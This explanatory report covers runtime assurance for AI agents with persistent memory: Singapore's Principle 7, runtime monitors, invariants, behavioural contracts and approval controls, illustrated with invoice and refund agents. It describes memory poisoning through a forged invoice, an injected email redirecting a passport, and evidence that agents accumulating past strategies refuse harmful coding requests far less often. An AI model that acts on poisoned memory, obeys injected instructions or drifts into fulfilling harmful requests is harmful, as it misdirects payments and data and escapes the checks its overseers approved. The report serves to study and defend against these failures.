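# Runtime assurance for AI agents: keeping memory and state within the properties checked at approval

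## What runtime assurance requires of a deployed agent

Runtime assurance for AI agents is the principle that an agent in operation must continue to satisfy the properties people checked before approving it. The idea comes from the engineering of aircraft and other safety-critical machines. It matters for AI agents because many now keep information from one session to the next, and that information can change what an agent does even if its model and code stay the same. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus, a report by an international group of researchers, AI companies and government bodies, listed runtime assurance as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

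### How an agent's memory works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces text, and the surrounding software treats some of that text as a request to search a database, edit a file or send a payment. The software returns the result to the model, which then produces more text. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can draw only on its context: the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. A session is one continuous run of this loop, such as a conversation or a single task. When the session ends, the context normally disappears.

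Long-term memory is information an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in a later one. It can include facts (a customer pays in euros), records of past episodes (what the agent tried last Tuesday and how it went), learned skills (a script that worked once and can be reused) or searchable documents.

Take an agent that pays supplier invoices. An employee mentions that a supplier, Norland, bills in euros. The model outputs a request to save this, and the memory software writes the sentence to a database, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Three weeks later, in a new session with an empty context, another employee asks the agent to pay Norland's latest invoice. The memory software computes an embedding *q* of the request and compares it with the embedding *m* of each stored note, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

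similarity(*q*, *m*) = *q* · *m* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

It copies the notes with the highest scores into the context. The context now includes the sentence about euros, and the payment goes out in euros.

That score does not account for whether a note is true, who supplied it or whether it is still current. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, points out that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval.

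An attacker can use the same cycle. Suppose one Norland invoice is a forgery, with a line of small print about a new bank account, and the agent saves the new account number as a fact. This is memory poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious content in an agent's memory to affect later sessions. Without any further action by the attacker, the next genuine invoice from Norland will prompt the agent to retrieve the false number, and the money will go to the wrong account.

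Information can also become wrong or incomplete without an attacker. A context has a maximum size, and when a long session fills it, many agents replace the older part with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The summary may keep the gist of an approval but omit its condition. Ding and colleagues describe a similar loss when software condenses stored memories: the summary can omit the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still do well on tests of overall recall.

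An agent's accumulated state is everything it has gathered since approval that can affect its next action. Besides memories, this may include unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials, files and instructions to act when some event occurs. A saved credential, for instance, can allow access long after the user meant to end it.

Developers of agents that reset after each task have a fairly simple safety argument. As Ding and colleagues put it, the agent is well behaved if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. The argument fails once state persists. In the Norland case, the employee's request is clean and the agent has permission to make payments, but the attacker still gets the money.

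### Principle 7 and its division of duties

Runtime assurance is Principle 7 of the Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, an agent's accumulated state and actions must continue to satisfy the validated properties, even as its inputs and environment change. The Consensus, whose main report covers research priorities, grew out of the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organised in May 2026.

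A validated property is a statement about the agent's state or behaviour that somebody checked before approval, such as "The agent pays only accounts on the approved supplier list". The agent's approval baseline is its recorded state and test results at the moment of approval. According to the contributors, runtime assurance should let developers and deployers tell whether an agent has drifted since validation and correct the drift before it does harm. However, the amount of change doesn't determine whether the agent still has its validated properties. It may still pay only approved accounts after adding ten thousand notes, or stop doing so after adding one.

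The companion report divides the work as follows.

| Party | Duties under Principle 7 |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Protect learned skills and searchable document collections against poisoning; build memory checkpoints (saved copies) that make rollback possible; check new information before it enters long-term memory |
| Deployers | Configure session isolation, which keeps each session's state separate; set thresholds for intervention that suit their own setting; maintain policies on memory retention, access and rollback |
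| Cloud platforms | Provide an isolated runtime that contains each session's state, memory and resources, and clear them when the session ends |
| Shared | Run continuous monitoring and drift detection independently of the agent |

The invoice case shows why an independent monitor is needed. If the operator asks the agent whether its payments are in order, the agent will answer from the same memory that holds the false account number. But the guidance leaves open who should run the monitor. The developer may build it, the platform may provide it, or somebody else may operate it, and a deployer who buys an agent from one company and hosts it with another could easily end up with none. The guidance under Principle 7 also doesn't make anyone responsible for recording the approval baseline, which a drift detector needs for comparison with the present agent.

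The platform's duty to clear session state is also in some tension with the purpose of long-term memory, which is to keep information after a session ends. Clearing a session doesn't remove notes already saved to long-term memory, so the platform has to rely on the developer's check on new information. Ding and colleagues call that check "the missing gate" in the life of stored state, and rollback "the rarest capability". They coded 435 works, which they present as a scoped map of the field and not a full census, and found more work on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up. Principle 7 is therefore most demanding in the areas where developers have the least research to draw on.

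The companion report offers expert consensus on emerging practice as its evidence. The contributors drew on research papers, developers' documentation, standards and laws, and they treated independent adoption of a practice by several organisations as a sign of convergence. Conference participants and other experts reviewed the text over several rounds. The examples under Principle 7 include IBM's AGENTSAFE, a framework in which auxiliary agents watch the main one, and a Tencent Cloud service that gives each session its own virtual machine. Such controls are worth taking seriously because several companies describe or build them, but that does not show how often they work. The report contains no trial comparing agents with and without the duties of Principle 7 in place, and the contributors call their findings exploratory.

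The ten principles address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. They do not cover agents that pursue misaligned goals while working as their engineers built them. Agents that improve themselves through experience remain an open problem in the report because their properties keep changing.

### Approval, monitoring and the stop button

Runtime assurance is easy to confuse with validation before deployment, which is Principle 4. In validation, developers and deployers test the agent and set criteria for its release based on its autonomy, its powers and the sensitivity of its work. Testing an agent with an empty memory gives little information about the same agent after a year of storing notes, and runtime assurance is meant to cover that year. The two overlap, since the contributors say under Principle 4 that approval cannot be a one-time decision. An operator who reruns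 the original tests on the live agent is acting on both principles.

General monitoring looks for trouble of any kind. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, suggests alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls in a short time. It also acknowledges that the volume of logs makes it hard to extract anything useful as fast as agents act. The payment to the false Norland account would set off neither alert, because the agent has permission to pay and pays once. A monitor would catch it only if it checked each payment against the validated property, here the list of approved accounts. It could catch the problem three weeks earlier if it also checked the memory store.

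Interruptibility (Principle 8) means that human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Operators need to know when to use these mechanisms, and runtime assurance is supposed to provide that information. Stopping the agent does not change its stored state. If an operator halts the invoice agent in the evening and restarts it in the morning, the false account number will still be in the database, and the agent will retrieve it at the next request about Norland. Principle 7 requires that developers be able to restore the agent's memory, while reversal under Principle 8 extends to effects on the outside world, such as a payment that has already left the bank.

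### Runtime verification and the Simplex architecture

Computer scientists have long checked running programs against written rules. In runtime verification, engineers write a specification, derive a monitor from it, and arrange for the program to send the monitor a stream of events. The monitor gives a verdict on whether the stream satisfies the specification, and may trigger a correction. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu did early work on the method at NASA's Ames Research Center, for spacecraft, rovers and aircraft, and the name dates from a workshop in 2001. A rule for the invoice agent could be that nobody's invoice gets paid without an earlier approval. For every invoice *i*:

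always ( pay(*i*) → previously approve(*i*) )

The monitor needs one bit of memory per invoice. The bit starts at 0 and becomes 1 when approve(*i*) occurs, and the monitor signals a violation if pay(*i*) arrives while the bit is still 0. Monitoring works on the real system, so engineers do not need to build a faithful mathematical model of it. However, it covers only the runs that actually happen, whereas a proof about a model can cover every run the model allows.

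The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a response for when a violation is near. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, runs a machine such as an aircraft or an industrial plant. A simple, verified controller stands by. Let *S* be the set of states within the machine's safety limits. Let *R* be a smaller set inside *S*, containing the states from which the simple controller would keep the machine inside *S* if it took over at once. A decision module predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the machine. If the predicted state lies in *R*, the command goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The safety argument depends on the simple controller, the decision module and the calculation of *R*, so it holds even if the complex controller is opaque. Aerospace engineers use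 the term runtime assurance for such arrangements, including systems that take control from a pilot to pull an aircraft away from the ground.

Some of this carries over to language agents. A monitor can check a payment request as strictly as any other program event, because the request has a fixed format with an amount and an account number. The set *S* is harder to define. Engineers can define it for an aircraft because altitude, speed and bank angle are numbers with known limits, and equations of motion predict how a command will change them. A language agent's state consists largely of sentences, and there is no obvious measure of how close it is to an unsafe state. Changing one digit in a stored account number can have a large effect on payments, while rewriting all of the agent's notes on office etiquette may have none. No equation predicts what the model will output once a given note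 enters its context. People may also disagree about what belongs in *S*. A finance department might regard a payment to an unlisted account as unsafe in every case, while the sales team wants exceptions for new suppliers.

A trusted fallback is often missing as well. For the invoice agent, the simplest fallback is to refuse the payment and call a human. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, similarly recommends that the system deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Refusal works well where waiting does little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database between servers may leave both copies unusable, and there may be no simpler, verified program that can finish the job. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory helps only if the copy predates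 the fault.

### What Singapore, the EU and China ask for

The companion report cites three official texts in support of Principle 7, but all three are less demanding than the principle. IMDA's framework comes closest. Its first version, from January 2026, advises organisations to keep testing an agent after deployment to make sure that it still performs as intended despite any "model drift" or change in its environment. The companion report describes IMDA as "mandating" this assurance, but the framework uses advisory phrases such as "should consider", and its sentence on testing after deployment does not mention memory.

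IMDA suggests matching the level of human review of an alert to the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may justify halting the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic malfunction may justify terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

Version 1.5 goes further on runtime controls. IMDA notes there that safeguards fixed at design time may not catch every risk, and gives rate limits and input checks as examples of controls that act while the agent runs. For higher-risk actions, it asks organisations to consider using fixed rules in the surrounding system rather than instructions in the agent's prompt. An access control that blocks a tool is more robust than an instruction not to use it. The same reasoning would favour a fixed rule on what may enter memory, although IMDA does not draw that conclusion.

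The new version also recommends that organisations manage change by defining which events trigger a review, because a change to one agent can cascade through connected workflows. A new model version is an obvious trigger, but memory fits this scheme badly because an agent may save notes many times a day and nobody proposes them in advance. IMDA's framework names memory poisoning among the common threats to agents, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Yet only one of the sample controls in version 1.5 concerns memory, and it limits several agents' access to shared memory. For a fuller list, IMDA refers readers to guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and its Government Technology Agency.

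Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding but narrower. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter the market or service. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. An agent that writes its own conclusions to memory and later retrieves them has this kind of loop. It is less clear whether the agent "continues to learn" in the legal sense, since its model stays fixed while its memory grows. The companion report interprets the provision as covering corrupted memory and state, which is reasonable, though the article mentions neither. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that pays invoices generally would not. The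 EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, so there is no enforcement practice to learn from yet.

In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is drafting a *Basic Specification for Agent Safety*. According to the companion report, the draft is to set out a security framework for an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. It would therefore treat memory as needing its own protection, alongside inputs and outputs. TC260 has also released a separate practice guideline on deploying and using agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guideline's purpose as helping individuals and organisations to assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents securely, in line with China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. The Singapore contributors leave decommissioning to future work, although an agent's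 stored memories and credentials can outlast the agent.

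## Which properties can be carried forward from approval

An operator can recheck some validated properties on a running agent at any time. Checking others requires thousands of tasks or a comparison with a run that never happened. For those, the operator has to infer from the approval that the properties still hold, and that inference can fail in several places.

For example, an online shop might use a refund agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, pays refunds and saves notes for later sessions. Before launch, the shop checks four properties. The last column of the table refers to a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions.

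| Validated property | What it constrains | What a check needs | What one trace can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stores no card numbers | One state | A scan of the stored data | Whether the property holds in each recorded state |
| The agent pays no refund above 100 euros without approval | A sequence of actions | A record of approvals and refunds | Whether the agent has broken the rule so far |
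| The agent pays unrequested refunds in at most 1% of test cases | A rate over many tasks | A large sample of tasks | Nothing by itself |
| One customer's data never affects another's answers | A relation between runs | Runs that differ only in one customer's data | At most, that a visible leak has occurred |

### Four kinds of property

Software can scan the memory store for strings of digits that have the length of a card number and pass the checksum card issuers use. A clean scan shows that the store contains no card numbers at that moment, provided the scan recognises every form a card number can take. A scan for digits would miss a number that a customer spelled out in words.

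The approval rule needs a monitor with a little memory, like the one for invoices described earlier. If a refund of 150 euros goes out before anyone has approved it, the agent has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. A single trace is enough to establish a violation, but not to establish that the agent will obey the rule tomorrow. Three refunds of 90 euros on the same order satisfy the rule as worded, though the shop presumably wanted to prevent them. To catch them, a monitor would need to keep a running total for each order.

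Some rules about sequences require something to happen later. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a rule that requires a confirmation after each refund stays pending until the agent sends the confirmation. If the trace stops before then, the monitor cannot reach a final verdict. ContrAgent, the system the paper describes, therefore prompts the agent to meet the obligation at once and rejects any other action it proposes. The monitor can then reach a verdict one step later, but the agent can no longer choose when to confirm.

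A single trace covers only one case or a few, so it can't establish whether the agent meets the 1% limit, whether or not it contains an unrequested refund. An agent with twice the permitted rate would still get through 100 independent cases without an unrequested refund about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). The rate also depends on the mix of cases. If customers learn which complaints tend to produce refunds, they will send more of them, and the live rate will rise above the tested one even though the agent hasn't changed.

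The rule on customers' data is harder still. It says that if two runs are alike except for what the shop holds about customer A, then customer B gets the same answers in both. A language model's output can vary even between identical runs, so the rule has to compare probabilities:

P(answer to B | A's data = *x*) = P(answer to B | A's data = *y*), for all *x* and *y*

A live trace contains the answer B received, but not the answer B would have received if A's data had been different. Computer scientists call a condition that compares possible runs in this way a hyperproperty. The trace is good evidence of a leak if A's home address appears in B's answer, but a reader would probably not notice if A's complaint made the agent more suspicious of B. The shop can run pairs of tests on a copy of the agent, changing A's data between them, but it can try only a few of the possible changes.

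The shop can often replace a property that is hard to check with a stricter one that is easy to check. It could require that a session for customer B reads only B's records and general product information that contains no customer data. A log of database reads is enough to reveal a breach of this rule. If the rule holds, and nothing else carries information from one customer to another, the original property also holds. But the agent can no longer learn from one customer's complaint that a certain kettle tends to leak. Similarly, the shop could require a request form on file before every refund. That would remove most of the doubt about whether refunds were requested, but it would make the agent somewhat less convenient.

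### The inductive argument

Repeating every approval test after every saved note would be slow and expensive. The alternative is an argument by induction:

1. The property held at approval.
2. Every permitted change preserves it.
3. No other change has occurred.

Therefore, the property holds now.

To write this as a statement about states and transitions, let *s*₀ be the agent's state at approval and *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ the states since then. Let *I*(*s*) mean that the property holds in state *s*, and let *s* → *s*′ mean that a permitted change leads from *s* to *s*′. The premises are:

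1. *I*(*s*₀)
2. For all *s* and *s*′, if *I*(*s*) and *s* → *s*′, then *I*(*s*′)
3. For every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, *s*ₖ → *s*ₖ₊₁

The property holds in *s*₀, and the change from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is permitted, so the property holds in *s*₁. Repeating this step shows that it holds in *s*₂ and in every later state up to the present one, *s*ₙ. A property that satisfies the first two premises is an invariant. The argument works for any number of changes, which makes it attractive for an agent that saves notes all day.

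An operator sometimes has to strengthen a property before the argument works. Suppose the shop forbids card numbers in the agent's notes, and one permitted change is to copy a passage from the email archive into a note. If the notes contain no card numbers but an old email does, copying the number from that email breaks the property. The first premise is then true, but the second is false. The shop can extend the property to cover the archive as well, or add a filter to the copying step.

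The approval rule depends on past events too, so the state has to include the relevant history, such as a list of approved orders. The same argument then applies. The 1% limit is hard to treat as an invariant, because *I*(*s*) would mean that an agent in state *s* pays unrequested refunds in at most 1% of test cases, and the only general way to show that a new note preserves this is to run the tests again. For the rule on customers' data, the invariant has to hold for pairs of states, which is manageable only if the shop isolates each customer's records instead of keeping one set of notes for all customers.

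### What approval tests establish

The premise that the property held at approval is the safest one for stored card numbers, since a new agent's memory is usually empty. It is less certain for claims about behaviour, which rest on samples. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a certificate for agents in regulated industries. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry and its rules, and a language model judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios gets approval. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a human decision, and one below 80% cannot be deployed.

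The certificate also lists safety properties that must hold in every execution, but its verdict is an overall pass rate, so an agent could be approved after breaking one of those properties in a few scenarios. A 95% pass rate for the refund agent would strongly support some claims about rates, but if any of the failures were unapproved refunds, the agent would have broken the refund-approval rule.

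A second weakness is incomplete coverage. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of generating scenarios against a checklist of 125 legal requirements in finance, insurance and healthcare. Their own method covered 48.3% of the requirements on average, well short of the 95% their design calls for, and a common alternative based on invented customer profiles covered 33.1%. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, and the best of the four methods detected 57% of them when the tests ran. Gaps can also be narrow. An agent at a Vietnamese bank, running alongside the bank's normal checks, missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, a fault that tests with unaccented names would not have caught.

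### Whether permitted changes preserve the property

The second premise requires a change to preserve the property from every state in which the property holds. A filter that checks only the new note and ignores what the agent already has in memory cannot establish this when the property concerns the agent's behaviour, because two notes that are harmless alone can be harmful together.

One way around this is to check actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must supply a mathematical proof with every tool call. The parties first write a contract in a formal language, with conditions that must hold at every instant. When the agent proposes a call, a program named the Airlock generates the statement to be proved, which is that the call preserves the conditions whatever the outside world returns and whatever information is hidden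 from the agent. The Airlock makes the call only if a small proof checker accepts the proof. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message.

In their example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family with a budget of 2,000 euros and may send a passport only to the consulate. An injected email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere. The agent tries, but it would have to prove a false statement, so no valid proof exists. The Airlock does not need to detect that the email is an attack. Similarly, false notes in a refund agent's memory could lead it to propose an unapproved refund of 150 euros, but the Airlock would reject the call, so the second premise no longer depends on what the agent remembers.

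The guarantee depends on the Airlock having an accurate model of what each tool can do. If the model of a payment tool omitted a fee, a payment could exceed the budget despite a correct proof. Some conditions need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an expert, which may be a fixed language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. A proof then establishes only that the expert rated the hotel highly, and the hotel may still be unsuitable. Each condition must also hold or fail at a given instant, so a limit on the share of unrequested refunds would have to become a rule about individual refunds. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and developed the system for one agent under one contract.

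### Five invariants for stored state

Ding and colleagues approach the second premise differently, naming five invariants for how an agent's stored state changes. An agent that resets after each task satisfies all five trivially, because it carries no state from one task to the next. The table applies the invariants to the refund agent.

| Invariant | What it requires of the refund agent | A violation |
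|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | Saving or rewriting a statement gives it no more authority than its source had | A customer writes that refunds under 500 euros need no approval, and a later summary lists this as shop policy |
| Scope non-expansion | Information stays with the people, tasks and period it was meant for | A manager allows late returns for one order, and the agent allows them for everyone |
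| Deletion propagation | Deleting a record also deletes what the agent derived from it | The shop erases a customer's complaints, but she remains in the agent's summary of frequent complainers |
| Provenance preservation | Each item keeps a record of its source through every rewrite | The agent merges a courier's report with a customer's claim, and nobody can tell which of them said the parcel was damaged |
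| Rollback traceability | The shop can find the later notes and actions that depended on an item | The shop removes a false note but cannot tell which refunds it caused |

These are mostly rules about changes. A summary that reads "refunds under 500 euros need no approval" may be correct if a manager wrote the original, so scanning the current notes cannot reveal a violation of authority monotonicity. The memory software has to store each item's source, scope and authority so that it can compare the item before and after a change. In a pilot of their own evaluation protocol, Ding and colleagues found that existing memory software does not expose some of the fields such checks would need. They also note that nothing in a typical language agent stops an expired permission from enabling a tool call, or a learned procedure from overwriting a fact.

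The invariants are worth enforcing, but they do not guarantee the shop's four properties. The agent might save a true note about a loyal customer, with the right source and scope, and then use it as a reason to pay her a refund she never requested. It can also copy card numbers from note to note with their provenance intact. The invariants only limit how stored information can gain influence, so the shop still needs a separate rule for each outcome it cares about.

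### Behavioural contracts

Programmers have long used design by contract, in which they state what must be true before, during and after each operation of a program. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts this method to agents. A contract contains preconditions for the start of a session, invariants on the agent's states, governance policies on its actions, and recovery mechanisms. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may violate a soft constraint as long as it recovers within *k* steps. For the refund agent, the ban on unapproved refunds would be a hard constraint and a professional tone would be a soft one.

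Since a model's output varies, Bhardwaj states the guarantee as a probability. An agent satisfies its contract over a session if both of these hold:

P(the agent meets every hard constraint at every step) ≥ *p*

P(whenever the share of soft constraints met falls below 1 − *δ*, it returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps) ≥ *p*

An agent's ability to recover from violations makes a large difference over many steps. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability *q*, independently of the other steps. The probability that it complies throughout *T* steps is *q*^*T*. If it recovers from a violation with probability *r*, the probability that it recovers from every violation is at least 1 − *T*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). With *q* = 0.99 and *T* = 100, the probability of complying throughout is about 37%. With *r* = 0.95, the probability of recovering from every violation is at least 95%.

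Bhardwaj presents this as the step from an unreliable agent to a deployable one, but the two percentages measure different things. In the 95% case, the agent may still break its rules as long as it recovers afterwards. That is acceptable for tone but useless for refunds, because following the rules afterwards doesn't bring the money back. The bound weakens with time and reaches zero at 2,000 steps, which a busy agent could pass in a week. The independence assumption is also doubtful for an agent with long-term memory, since a false note can cause the same violation every time the agent retrieves it.

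The main experiment used a contract for a financial adviser and seven models from six companies. Each model ran 30 six-turn sessions with the contract and 30 without. On average, the agents satisfied 97.3% of the hard constraints with the contract and 96.1% without it. The difference was statistically significant for two models, Mistral Large 3 (88.2% against 83.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (94.6% against 91.4%). These averages can make compliance look better than it was, because Bhardwaj defines a single hard violation as a breach, and Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 of them per session under the contract.

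The paper's headline result is that monitored sessions contained about 6.15 violations of soft constraints each, while sessions without a contract contained about 0.10. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect and argues that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the data do not show this. He ran the transcripts of the uncontracted sessions through the same evaluator afterwards, and if they had contained six violations each, the evaluator should have found them. Either the agents behaved worse under the contract, perhaps because its rules and the correction messages changed their prompts, or the live evaluation and the replay measured different things.

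In longer sessions of 12 turns, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from all their soft violations, Llama 3.3 70B from half and Mistral Large 3 from 17%. The value of *r* therefore depends on the model, and a team that switches models has to measure it again. No session was long enough to show how well a contract works once an agent has stored months of notes.

A second difficulty arises when a property depends on two agents, for instance if a reviewer agent checks each refund the first agent proposes. Bhardwaj's original framework multiplies the agents' reliabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested that assumption over 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran the same model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different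 model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

Suppose one agent reviews another's refunds, and each fails on 5% of them. Both would fail on 0.25% of refunds if their failures were independent, but on about 4.7% if the failures had an overlap of 90%. The reviewer would then catch almost none of the other agent's failures. The shop would have to test the pair together, because approving each agent separately gives little information about the refunds that get past both.

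### Changes that bypass the permitted set

The third premise is that nothing has changed except in permitted ways. The shop controls what enters the agent's notes, but not everything that affects the agent's behaviour. The model's provider may replace it with a new version under the same name. A payment service may start to read amounts in cents instead of euros. The shop may also change its return policy while the agent's notes still describe the old one.

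*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) states the problem in terms of classical engineering contracts, which guarantee a result as long as certain assumptions about the environment hold. If any assumption is violated, the component may still work well, but the contract no longer guarantees that it will.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 40–60% of legitimate financial sessions because it misclassified phrases in the contract's rules, such as "prohibited" and "session termination", as harmful. He switched to a less restrictive filter and reworded the rules. If a platform introduced such a filter after approval, the agent would fail even though its model, notes and contract had not changed.

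Certificates can at least list the changes that end their validity. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit theirs to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate becomes invalid if the agent's code, the model version or the description of the industry changes. Their list omits memory, so the certificate would lapse after a trivial correction to the code but stay valid after the agent had saved a year of notes, unless it expired first. Including the stored state in the approval baseline would close this gap, but then every note would be a change to assess.

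### Approvals that lapse before the agent acts

The facts behind a decision can also change between the approval and the action. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may approve insurance claims below 5,000 dollars without a senior reviewer. It correctly approves a claim for 4,800 dollars, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. The agent still has permission to make payments and the approval is still on file, but the approval no longer covers the case. A monitor for the shop's rule on refunds above 100 euros would miss such a change if it only checked that somebody had once approved the order.

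Their solution separates an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the controller's current permission to act. The process works as follows:

1. The controller records every input to its decision: the amount, the evidence, the version of the policy and the approver's authority.
2. All later events go into a log that nobody can rewrite. If an event changes one of the recorded inputs, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again.
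3. Immediately before the payment, the software that holds the payment credentials checks that the allowance is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the payment.

The controller never reuses an old allowance, so it would have to make a new decision even if the estimate went back to 4,800 dollars. The log also keeps facts separate from the agent's own statements. In another example, software extracts three separate problems from an application to insure a building, and the agent condenses them into "one material issue". The controller keeps all three, so a reviewer can compare the summary with its source.

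This mechanism lets the operator partly check the third premise, because the controller looks for relevant changes instead of assuming there were none. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every irreversible or externally binding action is based on a decision that is still current when the action leaves the controller. All such actions must pass through the controller, every relevant event must reach the log in time, nobody may alter the log or the stored rules, and the final check must be inseparable from the action. The guarantee does not cover a revised estimate that sits unread in somebody's inbox, or a fact that influenced the decision but was not recorded as an input.

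They tested the design on 42 scripted cases, 27 with faults and 15 without. In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval. The comparison system, which decided once and did not recheck, let all 15 actions through. The new controller identified all 15 and held 14 of the actions before they took effect. It had released the remaining action while the approval was still valid, but the facts changed before the payment was complete, so the controller could only arrange compensation.

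The extra caution took up more of people's time, because the controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, while the comparison system sent five. The controller also delayed one faultless case because the amount had changed, even though it stayed within the permitted limit. The results also depended on which inputs were recorded. In five further cases full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as relevant made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five valid allowances, while the selective version did neither.

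The test shows that the rules work as intended, but not how often approvals lapse in practice or how well the controller would find the relevant inputs in a real business. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases, the rules and the expected outcomes, and the test used no language model. They acknowledge that, by design, their comparison system could not notice changes, and that an ordinary policy check just before each payment could catch many of the same problems. Such a check would have stopped the 7,200-dollar claim. Two of the four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in such controllers.

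### Changes approved in advance

An approval can cover only an agent's current state, or also a range of future changes. If the shop approves the refund agent exactly as it stands on Monday, the approval no longer applies once the agent saves its first note on Tuesday. The shop can instead approve the agent together with a description of the changes it may undergo, and the approval then lasts as long as the changes fit the description. This description defines the permitted changes in the inductive argument, and the reviewer has to be satisfied that they preserve the validated properties.

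The EU AI Act allows this in Article 43(4). A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after it enters the market or service, this does not apply to changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to explain how the provider will ensure continuous compliance. As with Article 15, it is unclear whether this provision covers an agent's growing memory.

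American law has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve or clear a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance on devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol sets the acceptance criteria in advance. For example, a manufacturer might plan to use images from a new type of scanner to retrain a program that reads scans, and to release the new version only if its accuracy stays above a stated level.

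The FDA reviews the plan before the device reaches patients, but under the EU Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants, do the conformity assessment themselves. The same company therefore lists the permitted changes and decides whether they are safe.

A plan for the refund agent could allow new notes, in fixed fields, about product faults and delivery preferences, and forbid notes about approvals or shop policy. It could require the shop to rerun the approval tests after every thousand notes and restore an earlier memory if the agent fails. The limit of 100 euros could be kept in a separate document with its own version number, as *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends for limits that change faster than the behaviour they govern. The shop could then raise the limit to 150 euros without rewriting the rest of the agent's contract, although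 someone would still have to approve the change.

Free-text notes are the difficult part of such a plan. The FDA's guidance calls for specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and "the agent may save whatever seems useful" is not specific. Under the guidance, the plan should also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. An agent that keeps separate notes for each customer changes differently for each one, so the shop would have to test a sample of those histories or restrict the notes so that their differences could not affect a refund.

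## How accumulated memory changes an agent's behaviour

An agent can lose a validated property through ordinary use, without an attack. The notes it saves can change its behaviour even if every one is permitted and true. Agents copy past actions that earned good feedback, apply a user's personal preferences to unrelated work, act on outdated facts, and lose instructions when software shortens their context. Most of the evidence comes from tests that researchers designed to provoke these failures. The evidence from real use consists of one user's account of a deleted inbox and a sample of 44 recorded coding sessions, and mainly concerns lost instructions.

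### Experience from past tasks

Some agents keep a record of earlier tasks and consult it to do better on later ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes agents less safe. The researchers ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into written strategies, on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model. The agent worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds, collecting strategies as it went. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, once with an empty memory and once with the strategies in its context.

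| Response to harmful requests | Empty memory | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

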